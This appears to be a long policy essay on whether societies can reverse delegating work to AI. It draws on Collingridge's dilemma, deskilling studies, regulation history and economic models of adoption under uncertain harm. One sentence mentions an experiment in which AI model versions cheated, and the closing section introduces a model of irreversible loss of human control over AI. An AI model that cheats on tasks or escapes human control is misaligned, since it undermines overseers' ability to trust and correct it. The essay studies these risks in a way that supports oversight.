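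*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended, and 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. In its data, the ban reduced productivity, as measured by code contributions and new projects, by 6.4%, and programmers took up fewer new programming languages. Novices' productivity depended most on ChatGPT, nearly the opposite of the earlier result. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge work that proceeds in cycles of design, coding and testing. Their longer window is better suited to measuring lasting effects, but it also leaves more time for unrelated differences between the countries to affect the results.

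Either way, losing ChatGPT reduced these programmers' output by a few percent at most. But ChatGPT was only four months old, so they had all worked without it until recently. They could also use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, and some used VPNs to get around the ban. The Italian ban therefore shows that an early reversal caused little disruption, as Collingridge would have predicted. A ban in late 2026 would affect programmers who hand whole tasks to AI agents, including some who have never worked without them.

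### Whether people lose the skill to take over

An organisation that relies on staff to take over from AI needs them to keep their skills. The most cited evidence that staff might lose them comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools can help doctors by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

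In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after it came into routine use there. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in unaided examinations, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) in the three months before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

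If AI caused that fall, the effect was large and appeared within months in doctors who had been doing the job for years. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to a period with AI. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the rate may have varied with the season. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI on the patients in whom they expected to find something, which would lower the rate among the rest.

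A Norwegian trial tested more directly what happens when doctors stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

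Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when their unaided performance fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial was small, however. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. This makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, and their growing experience could have hidden a loss.

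The evidence that skilled people forget how to work without AI is therefore weaker than the Polish study alone suggests. But all the doctors in both studies had learned the procedure before using the tool, so neither study can show how well someone who trained with AI from the start would do without it. For an organisation that wants to be able to return to working without AI, it may matter more whether it still employs and trains people at all.

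### One office and a whole society

Suppose the benefits office needs 400 assessors to decide claims without AI, and each experienced assessor can train one newcomer a year. The number of assessors can double every year, so an office with n assessors left needs about log₂(400/n) years to recover. With 200 left it needs one year, with 50 it needs three, and with 12 or 13 it needs five. With none left, the office has to work out the job again from the manuals.

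A single office can avoid most of this delay by hiring assessors from a neighbouring town. If every office has delegated, the neighbours have no assessors to spare, and the whole country has to wait while new ones are trained. Reversal can therefore be easy for one organisation acting alone but very hard for all of them at once. If an official asked each office whether it could manage without AI, they might all honestly say yes, because each is counting on hiring the same few people.

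Society's reliance also depends on things that no single office controls. Colleges may close their courses for assessors, and parliament may require claims to be decided so quickly that only software can meet the deadlines. If one office's supplier goes bankrupt, it may do little harm as long as other suppliers remain, but a country whose offices all use the same two or three models has fewer alternatives. The second premise can therefore hold for a society even if every contract lets the customer leave.

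### How soon reversal becomes costly

When a particular system is at fault, institutions usually seem able to remove it fast enough. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours, and the Pentagon removed one from its classified networks in seven months. If the benefits office finds a serious pattern of wrongful refusals in month 18, it could plausibly have a different system running by month 25. Wrongful refusals in the meantime would still do harm, but the office could still correct its mistake.

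Aggregate effects take longer to detect, perhaps eight years for a slow decline in junior hiring, so how fast people leave an occupation matters. Suppose offices stop hiring assessors but dismiss nobody, and 10% of those remaining leave each year. After eight years 43% are left, and rebuilding the workforce at the rate above would take a little over a year. If offices also dismiss people, and the number falls by 30% a year, only 6% are left after eight years and rebuilding takes about four years. A country that dismissed seven-eighths of its assessors in the first year would already need three years to replace them, long before the aggregate effects could be detected.

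These numbers are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the money, willing trainees and courses are still available. They also leave out the data centres, whose owners would keep pressing for more delegation. Going by these numbers, though, how quickly delegation becomes hard to reverse seems to depend mainly on how quickly organisations shed the people who could do the work, and much less on how quickly they install the software. An office can install a system in weeks and still go back easily for years if it keeps its assessors.

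## Whether there is a time between too early and too late

The dilemma depends on its third premise, that the evidence for an intervention (date K) arrives only after the last practical chance to make it (date C). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson's article in the UCLA Law Review, tests this premise against about forty years of regulation. For each kind of risk, Parson looks at how much people knew and how able they were to act, which required technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. He finds that they quite often had enough knowledge and control at the same time.

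### Risks that societies brought under control

Most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. A regulator who knows what soot does to lungs can set limits for a new kind of power station without understanding how it works, so K comes early. According to Parson, advocates of control still tend to fail in their first attempt or two, and win later because the harm grows too large to dismiss and engineers find cheaper remedies.

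This changes the picture of K and C in two ways. First, acting requires support as well as knowledge. If S is the date at which enough people with power back the measure, the good time to act runs from K or S, whichever is later, to C. Second, C can move. By the 1970s Americans depended on cars far more than anyone did in 1908, but dirty exhaust was much less entrenched than the car itself because carmakers could clean it up by fitting catalytic converters. Lead ruins a converter, so American regulators also made filling stations sell unleaded petrol.

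In other successes, people knew little but had strong control. Reactor safety is one example, although Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most clearly. Severe reactor accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so operators learn about them slowly. But there are few reactors, competent organisations run them, engineers can add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Parson cites estimates that Chernobyl will have killed about 4,000 people, mostly through later cancers, whereas pollution from American coal power killed 13,200 in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge such rare disasters, and he does not count nuclear waste or the diversion of material for weapons among the successes.

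Scientists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that an altered organism might escape and spread, and nobody knew how likely that was. Researchers paused the work, assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. They could do this because the field was small and relied on public money. A temporary pause also did little harm, so even weak evidence justified it and K came almost at the start. No catastrophe followed, though Parson allows that this may have been luck.

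### Risks that resisted control

Control took longer when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans for decades when Molina and Rowland found in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Such a finding is uncertain at first and threatens an established industry, so honest scientific doubt gets mixed up with commercial advocacy. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does.

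Other harms depend on how people respond to a technology. A smartphone affects road safety only if drivers look at it. Regulators can restrict the phone, which also takes away its benefits, or restrict using it while driving, which requires policing millions of drivers.

Parson's last group is weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks. Rules based on the name can restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Legislators who tried to ban cloning, for example, drew the boundaries so clumsily that researchers got around them with small advances.

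### Where delegation to AI belongs

Parson lists AI among the weakly defined technologies. The term covers the software in the benefits office, the tool that marks growths during a colonoscopy, and a chatbot. Delegation is easier to define. A ministry could forbid the office to refuse a claim unless an official has examined it, without defining AI. But the ministry would have to define "examined", because otherwise an official who spends three minutes on each file could say they had complied.

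Some harms of delegation, such as wrongful refusals, are familiar. Officials made them long before the office had software, and appeals and back payments already exist as remedies. The risk that a developer's most capable models cause a catastrophe is more like the nuclear case, since few companies can build such models and the work requires enormous data centres. However, most of the funding is private, and there is far less general agreement on strict control of these models than of reactors.

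The aggregate effects are among the harms that depend on how people respond. If a government can pay benefits without officials, it might ignore the public more, or voters might insist on new ways to hold it to account. Kulveit and colleagues warn of states that no longer need their citizens' work. This mechanism is also partly new, since states that live on oil revenue are only roughly comparable.

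Control may also not catch up with these effects the way it did with exhaust fumes, because the remedy becomes scarcer over time. Engineers made catalytic converters cheaper, but reducing dependence on AI requires people who can do the work, and they become harder to find as they leave the occupation. AI tutors might train replacements faster, but employers would still have to hire them. Parson himself counts late control as a success only if the environment suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime, and gradual disempowerment would be irreversible in practice.

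### Steering a technology while people use it

Some critics think the contrast between early and late is misleading. Kiran (2012), in *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, studied a Dutch project in telecare, the remote care of patients at home. He argues that designers should leave patients and staff room to shape how they use the equipment, rather than try to settle every ethical question through technical requirements. Genus and Stirling describe this as a "mid-stream" approach, in which people work out what a technology is for while it is still developing. Collingridge had faced the related criticism that he separated technology from society, and replied that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well".

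In the benefits office, assessors might notice in the third month that the software misreads claims from people with irregular earnings. The office could then send those claims to officials without waiting for a statute or a long study. For faults that staff can see, there is a time to intervene between too early and too late.

Steering the technology in the middle period requires staff who see the cases and have some say. In *Beyond checklists*, Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek describe how telecare created a new profession of "telenurses", and how some physicians refused the equipment because it moved part of their responsibility to telecare centres. Both groups could influence the technology because it still depended on them. An office that lets software decide claims and dismisses its assessors has lost the people who would steer the technology. The middle period therefore lasts only as long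 as the office keeps experienced staff close to the decisions it delegates.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. They argue that it relies on an outdated picture in which innovation runs in a line from science to the market and someone outside the process tries to control it. They also point out that Collingridge assumed science was much easier to control than the market. In their view, much research now has a practical purpose from the start, so people can debate the purpose before they know the consequences. In *Technology and the future*, Schmidt (2022) adds that many new technologies build on older ones, so people can feasibly anticipate some side effects early.

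A technology's purpose often does little to predict its side effects. Midgley wanted to cure engine knock, and debating that aim would not have revealed how much lead would end up in children's blood. But the intended result is part of what worries people about delegation to AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes its goal as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A parliament could debate whether it wants that outcome without first waiting eight years for a trend in junior hiring.

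De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, proposes matching the questions to the technology's maturity. Early on, people should examine who is promising what, on which assumptions, and who would live with the results. Detailed questions about consequences can wait until there is more evidence. In its first month the benefits office has no useful error statistics, but the ministry can already say whether it wants the software to clear a backlog or to replace the assessors. If it wants to replace them, that is a reason to consider limiting dismissals straight away. K then comes much earlier, at least for people who accept a stated aim as sufficient grounds. Others will reasonably object that plans fail, and that a ministry may not be candid about its own.

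### A clock for every model and every sector

The terms "early" and "late" also suggest that a technology has a single age. Veul and Krabbenborg (2024), in *Responsible retrospection*, point out that digital technologies remain malleable after they spread, and that people often use them while developers are still changing them. AI has many starting points, one for each new model and one for each sector that begins to delegate.

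It mostly helps that sectors delegate to AI at different times. If benefits offices delegate decisions in 2026 and courts wait until 2031, the courts can study five years of refusals and appeals while they still employ all their clerks. How much they learn depends on how similar the work is, but they get some of the knowledge that usually comes late while they are still at an early stage.

Each new model gives the supplier a chance to correct faults without a special recall, but it also makes the existing evidence less useful. Suppose the office needs 18 months of appeals to establish a pattern of wrongful refusals, and its supplier replaces the model every six months. The office will never have a full record for any version. It could combine the records if the versions behaved alike, but they may not. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often than the version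 before it.

If the number of assessors falls by 30% a year, 59% are left after 18 months and 34% after three years, however many new models arrive in that time. New models therefore keep pushing K later without changing C.

Offices can gather evidence sooner by pooling their records. A hundred offices using the same version would together receive as many appeals in six days as one office does in 18 months. Tribunals would still need time to decide the cases, but the offices could have their evidence before the next version arrived.

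### When use changes the standard

Even if the evidence arrives in time, people may by then judge it differently. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, examined how people gave privacy new meanings in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display. If using a technology changes people's values, then by the time its effects are known, people will judge them by different values from those held at the start. Kiran and colleagues give the larger example of the contraceptive pill, which contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships by separating sex from procreation. An assessment made before the pill was introduced would have relied on moral views that the pill later helped to change.

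The same could happen in the benefits office. Suppose claimants care about a quick decision and about a person considering their circumstances. Officials score 2 out of 10 for speed and 8 for personal consideration, while the software scores 9 and 3. At first, claimants give speed a weight of 0.3 and consideration 0.7, so officials win by 6.2 to 4.8. Three years later, claimants are used to getting an answer in two days and the weights have swapped. The software now wins by 7.2 to 3.8, although neither service has changed. The ministry should intervene according to the original values but leave the software alone according to the new ones.

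It isn't obvious which values should count. Claimants may have learned that six weeks without rent money is worse than they had thought, which would make the new weights better informed. Or they may have forgotten what it was like to have someone listen, and new claimants would never have known. The office could find out more by sending a random 5% of claims to officials and asking people who have experienced both services. This would also keep a few assessors in practice.

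The problem is smaller for severe harms, since a family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal would object under either set of weights. The problem is more serious for gradual disempowerment, because people who have grown up with little influence over institutions might not regard this as a loss. But values can also change in favour of intervention, as when the public stopped accepting levels of lead that industry scientists had called normal.

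People also disagree with one another at any given time. *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment for inclusive and responsible research* (Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2018) argues that fitting innovation to the needs of different groups of the public is a separate problem from foreseeing its effects. The claimants who are paid sooner and those whom the software wrongly refuses could agree on every fact and still want different things from the ministry.

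### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a good test of the assumption that early change is easy. They select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, so they are a form of delegation. Governments began discussing them about 13 years ago under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, when armies had few of them. AI and robotics researchers also warned about them early, in an open letter of July 2015 that Parson cites as one of a growing number of calls for strict control or prohibition.

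The governments agreed to start drafting rules only in November 2026, and even that agreement is weak. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report. The states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) found no firm commitment to rein in the weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Løvold and other reporters that armies are already deploying the technology on the battlefield.

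The information problem may explain some of the delay, because "autonomous weapon" is hard to define and in the first years nobody knew what armies would build. But it is a poor explanation for why governments were still arguing in 2026 over whether to negotiate at all.

The need for consensus explains more of why a measure that nearly every country supports can fail year after year. If each of 128 countries independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a text, it would pass only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). This is a simplification, because real governments influence one another and some have much stronger reasons to refuse, especially if they expect a rival to build the weapons anyway.

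A different procedure might help. After failing to agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines under this convention, governments negotiated one outside it in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, so the ban was easier to agree on partly because it left out some of the countries that mattered most.

A small group of scientists and funders could quickly stop work on recombinant DNA, but for autonomous weapons, S, the date at which a measure has enough support, has still not arrived. How easy it is to act early therefore seems to depend less on the age of the technology than on how many parties must agree and what they would give up. A ministry can restrict its own benefits office far more easily than a government can restrict every army.

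### How much of the third premise survives

The third premise is mostly false for faults in a particular system. Staff can find many of these faults while they can still change the system, and they get another chance with each new model, provided that their offices keep good records and retain enough people to act on them.

For aggregate effects, the premise is probably true if governments insist on statistical proof that delegation caused the harm, since that proof may come too late or never. But governments can act on weaker evidence. Keeping a small share of claims with officials costs little, and a ministry's stated plan to do without assessors might be reason enough to require this in the first month. Whether weak evidence also justifies a more expensive measure, such as slowing delegation across the economy, depends on how much people would lose by waiting and how much they would lose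 from the measure if the danger turned out not to be real.

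## Models of how fast to adopt when harm is uncertain

Economists have modeled how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful and that it may not be able to give up later. In these models, the society chooses between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence. Slowing adoption is one form of intervention, so the same calculations show when the benefits of intervening on delegation to AI outweigh the drawbacks.

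### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose the benefits office can dismiss its assessors now or in a year. If the software is sound, dismissing them saves $10 million, $2 million of it in the first year. If the software is flawed, dismissing them loses the office $8 million, because it cannot get them back. The director thinks the two cases are equally likely. On average, dismissing them now is worth $1 million (half of 10 minus half of 8), so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours doing so.

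But suppose that running the software alongside the assessors for a year would show whether it is sound. A director who waits gives up the first year's saving but dismisses the assessors only if the software works. Waiting is therefore worth $4 million on average (half of $8 million). The extra $3 million is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of wild land, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits this value and therefore approves too many irreversible projects. Their argument applies even to people who don't mind risk, such as this director, who cares only about averages.

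Waiting is worthwhile here only because the director learns something during the year and the decision is hard to reverse. If the director learned nothing, the office would face the same gamble with $2 million less to gain, and the gamble's average value would fall from $1 million to zero. If the director did learn something but a mistake could be undone at a total cost of $1 million, dismissing the assessors now would be worth $4.5 million, more than waiting.

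### A model of gradual adoption

Much of the later economic work on AI responds to the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024). The economy in the model has many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology of quality Q or a new one of quality N. A sector produces Q with the old technology and αN with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector. The new technology's quality grows at rate n, which is faster than the old technology's rate g.

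The new technology may also lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as causing mass unemployment or spreading disinformation that damages democracy. After a disaster, a sector that uses the new technology suffers damage of HN a year, where H differs between sectors. In the main version of the model, this damage is at least as large as the sector's output, so every sector would want to go back to the old technology. But each sector using the new technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

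Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that it is. If it is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year, so each year without one is mildly reassuring, and μ falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, μ falls to about 19% after one quiet year, 8% after 20, and 3% after 40. It falls at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, because study and testing are assumed to reveal harms whether or not it is in wide use. This assumption is called learning from time.

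A sector should adopt the new technology once

αN − Q > μλη [ Q/(ρ − g) + (H − α)N/(ρ − n) ]

where ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot go back. The bracket contains what it would then lose, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all the future damage in excess of what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g or ρ − n adds up these losses over all later years.

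In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, society discounts the future at 4%, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot go back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the two technologies start out equally good. At first, therefore, the new one offers no extra output and nobody should adopt it. As it pulls ahead and μ falls, the sectors with the least potential for harm go first. Solving the condition above with these numbers gives the following dates:

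| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

These timetables are very slow and depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. The timetables also depend heavily on the rate of learning. If a coming disaster took five years on average to arrive instead of 20, all sectors could adopt the slower-growing technology by about year 21.

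### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology starts to spread nine years earlier but takes 16 years longer to reach every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the delay. Damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, so a sector that cannot switch back loses more if the technology has improved quickly. Fast growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little of it. In the model, adoption falls to zero as n approaches ρ.

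This result depends heavily on how damage grows. When Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) hold damage fixed in their *Online Appendix*, faster growth leads to faster adoption, and the whole process takes much less time. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. They defend proportional damage on the grounds that people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system. That is plausible for disinformation, and also for a state's dependence on its officials, since a better system gives the state more reason to do without them. It is much less plausible for wrongful refusals, which a better system should make less often. So the paradox is a reason to slow only some kinds of delegation as AI improves.

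A firm can have a similar reason to wait even if AI harms nobody. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), an investor's model of AI in business, a firm can deploy a system now, run a pilot or wait. A firm that deploys now builds its work around today's AI and captures only part of any later improvement. Suppose it captures half, and running the system makes it 10% better at using AI. Each unit of further progress is then worth 0.55 to it (0.5 × 1.1). A firm that waits and has a 90% chance of adopting later can expect 0.9 per unit. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive the faster the firm expects AI to improve.

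Likewise, a pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns from it is worth more than it costs. But Tewari leaves out competition, and a firm that expects to lose customers to its rivals may not be able to wait.

### Firms that adopt too fast

So far, Acemoglu and Lensman's model has assumed a planner who counts all the damage. A private firm adopts earlier because it counts only the damage it bears itself. In their illustration, a firm bears the square root of the damage to society, so damage of 4 counts as 2. Firms then adopt the slower-growing technology in every sector by about year 31, instead of the planner's year 43, and the faster-growing one by about year 40 instead of year 59.

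Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Those companies would then have a reason to be among the first to adopt AI, even though their sector should adopt it last.

A government could correct both mistakes with a separate tax for each sector. If F is the damage that the firm bears, the right tax on using the new technology is

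μλη(H − F)N/(ρ − n)

For a sector where H is 4 and F is 2, with the slower-growing technology, the tax is 71% of the sector's output at the start and 19% in year 30. It falls because people gradually become more confident that no disaster is coming. The tax would not eventually fade away if the technology improved faster than people learned (n larger than λ).

A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. If firms bear the least harm in the sectors that harm society most, then under the best single tax no sector adopts until a certain date, when all adopt at once. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always do better than leaving firms alone by barring the more harmful sectors from adopting until a later date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often means a supervised trial. They see a similar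 approach in the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on uses it classes as high-risk.

A regulator setting such a rule must know roughly how harmful AI would be in each sector, which, according to Collingridge, people don't know early on. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that it is reasonable to assume some knowledge. That seems right for the effects of a single system, because a rough ranking needs much less evidence than a forecast. A ministry can tell that a mistake about somebody's rent money matters more than a bad film recommendation without knowing how often either will happen. Ranking by aggregate effects would be much harder.

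### When harms show only in use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans objects to the assumption that people learn about AI's harms just by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". He instead models learning from use, in which people discover harms only when AI is used in the real world, and discover them sooner when it is used more widely. Delaying adoption then also delays learning about the harms. Gans argues that laboratory tests can identify a system's direct effects but not those that depend on how people respond. In schools, for example, AI might demotivate students or give them new ways to learn.

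Acemoglu and Lensman had anticipated part of this objection. In their 2023 working paper, they wrote that they made the assumption mostly for simplicity, but added that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. Acemoglu and Lensman could be right about the effects of single systems, and Gans about aggregate effects.

A two-period example shows how much depends on this. Full adoption brings a benefit B of 1 in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage H of 4 in each period. People value the second period at β = 0.9 times the first. Let x be the share of the economy that adopts in the first period. If people learn from time, study reveals a real harm with probability one half, whatever x is. If they learn from use, the probability is x, so they learn nothing if no one adopts. There are no false alarms.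 If adoption is irreversible, the share in the second period cannot be lower than x.

If nobody could learn anything, the technology would be worth adopting whenever μ is below 25%, since 1 − 4μ is then positive. With learning, the best policies are as follows, with their expected values in brackets:

| How people learn | Reversible? | 20% chance of harm | 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From time | Yes | Adopt fully (0.65) | Wait, then adopt if nothing is found (0.23) |
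| From time | No | Wait, then adopt if nothing is found (0.45) | Wait, then adopt if nothing is found (0.23) |
| From use | Yes | Adopt fully (0.92) | Adopt fully (0.43) |
| From use | No | Adopt 69%, then the rest if no harm appears (0.43) | Adopt nothing (0) |

In the column for a 30% chance of harm, adopting fully in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.3 × 4). If people learn as time passes, they have no reason to accept that loss. They can wait, and if study finds no harm, the chance of harm falls to about 18% and adoption becomes worthwhile.

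If people learn from use and can stop using the technology, they incur the same loss of 0.2 but find out for certain whether it is safe. There is a 70% chance that it proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.63 today. The net gain is 0.43, so a planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good should still adopt it to find out.

If people learn only from use and cannot reverse adoption, full adoption loses 0.38, because a harmful technology does damage in both periods. Adopting in only part of the economy reduces the loss, but even the best share, 38%, loses about 0.06. The planner therefore adopts nothing, learns nothing, and faces the same 30% chance of harm in the next period. Collingridge feared that a society would adopt a technology before understanding it, but here the same dilemma stops a careful planner from adopting it at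 all.

### How sensitive the answers are

With learning from use and reversible adoption, full adoption is worthwhile if

μ < (1 + β)B / (H + βB)

which is 0.39 in the example. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only if

μ < B / ((1 + β)H − βB)

which is 0.15. Between 0.15 and about 0.29 the best first-period share is

x = 1/2 + (B − μH) / (2βμ(H − B))

and above 0.29 it is zero. The share is a half when the technology would just break even without any learning. Wider use makes it likelier that a harm comes to light, but it also leaves less of the economy to protect once it does. The benefit from learning is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest when x is a half.

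These formulas come from the payoffs in Gans's model and differ in places from those in the 2024 conference draft. The draft's first formula has a minus sign that would allow adoption up to a 61% chance of harm, although adoption at 50% would lose 0.55. The draft also extends partial adoption to a 33% chance of harm, because it doesn't compare the best partial share with adopting nothing. At a 20% chance of harm, its formula for the share gives 94% instead of 69%. These differences don't affect the conclusion that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially where people can reverse it. The version Gans published in 2025 has the same conclusion.

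When adoption is irreversible, the best first-period adoption share drops abruptly from about 41% of the economy to zero as the chance of harm rises from 28% to 29%. Nobody can estimate the chance of serious harm from delegation to AI that precisely, so the model gives little practical guidance in this range.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* overstates the paper's result by saying that the precautionary argument "is turned on its head" when people can assess harms only through real use. In the example, that holds only where adoption is reversible. Where it is irreversible, a 20% chance of harm is a reason to hold some adoption back, and a 30% chance is a reason to hold all of it back. The table also doesn't show that use reveals more harms than study does, because it assumes that full use reveals every harm and study only half. Gans makes no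 general claim about which is more reliable.

Two changes to the example would let the stuck planner adopt. One is to reduce the possible harm. If H were 2 instead of 4, full adoption would be worth 0.76 at a 30% chance of harm, even if it could not be reversed. Gans therefore recommends investing early in ways to limit the damage, such as social security, education and cyber-security. He adds that this can reduce the need to learn quickly, since there is less harm to avoid.

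The other is to allow more than two periods. Suppose the economy continues indefinitely and 5% of it adopts the technology for 12 periods. If the technology is harmful, each period has a 5% chance of revealing the harm. If no harm has appeared by the end, the rest of the economy adopts. At a 30% chance of harm, this plan is worth about 0.47, compared with 0 for adopting nothing. It works because knowledge accumulates while only 5% of the economy is at risk. Gans also suggests that, over more periods, low initial adoption may be worthwhile for the sake of learning.

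But the plan depends on a small trial revealing harm in proportion to the trial's size. That assumption is reasonable for wrongful refusals, which appear in a few offices as well as in hundreds, but not for aggregate effects, which appear only when many organisations delegate. For aggregate effects, a planner may remain stuck in the bottom row of the table however many periods there are.

### Trials and speed limits

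Several later models address who should decide when to expand. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) start from the disagreement between developers and the public about the risks. Suppose the public expects a system to do $10 million of damage and its developer expects $2 million. If the government makes the developer pay for any damage, the developer expects to pay $2 million and releases the system too readily. To correct for this, the government would need to know how optimistic the developer is, but the developer's beliefs are private.

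Guerreiro and colleagues show that two-stage approval solves the problem in their model. The regulator either permits release outright or first requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes at any point. They cite Project Glasswing as a recent example of a limited release. In that project, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the model's risks.

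How much a trial can reveal is again an assumption. In their model, the probability of getting useful information from m users is (m/κ)ᵃ, where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and a is below 1. If a is 0.5, a trial with a tenth of κ users has a 32% chance of producing useful information. For a harm that emerges only when nearly everyone has adopted, a would have to be well above 1. If a were 3, the same trial would have a 0.1% chance.

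In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning that comes both as time passes and as the technology is used. In their model, scaling up is irreversible, and the firm knows more than the regulator but either cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This is a cap on how far the firm may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows.

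A cap is enough because the firm is more eager to expand than society is. If the firm stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and society would want it to hold back for the same reasons. The regulator therefore does not need to find out what the firm knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, in a version of the model with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only such policy that a regulator would not later have reason to abandon.

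For the benefits office, a speed limit might let the software decide 10% of claims this year and more next year if appeals turn up nothing serious. The theorem does not supply the 10%, so the regulator still has to choose it by judging how likely and how severe the harm is. The two-period example shows that a small difference in that judgement can matter a great deal. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

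Gans (2024) prefers to deal with harm once it has appeared. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, he models two competing designs for a technology, either of which might be harmful, and again assumes that people learn about harm mainly through use. Funding the weaker design gives society something to switch to, but it can be better to put more research into the leading design until its benefits exceed its harm. In many of the cases he considers, making firms liable for the harm they cause works better than banning a design early, because firms then consider possible harm in their decisions.

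Liability could work well for wrongful refusals, where a claimant can identify the office and the supplier. It works poorly for aggregate effects, because if a thousand offices together remove a state's need to employ officials, no court could determine which of them caused the harm.

### Time to make a technology safer

In the models described so far, waiting is useful because people find out whether a technology is harmful. Waiting can also give them time to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and researching safety. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

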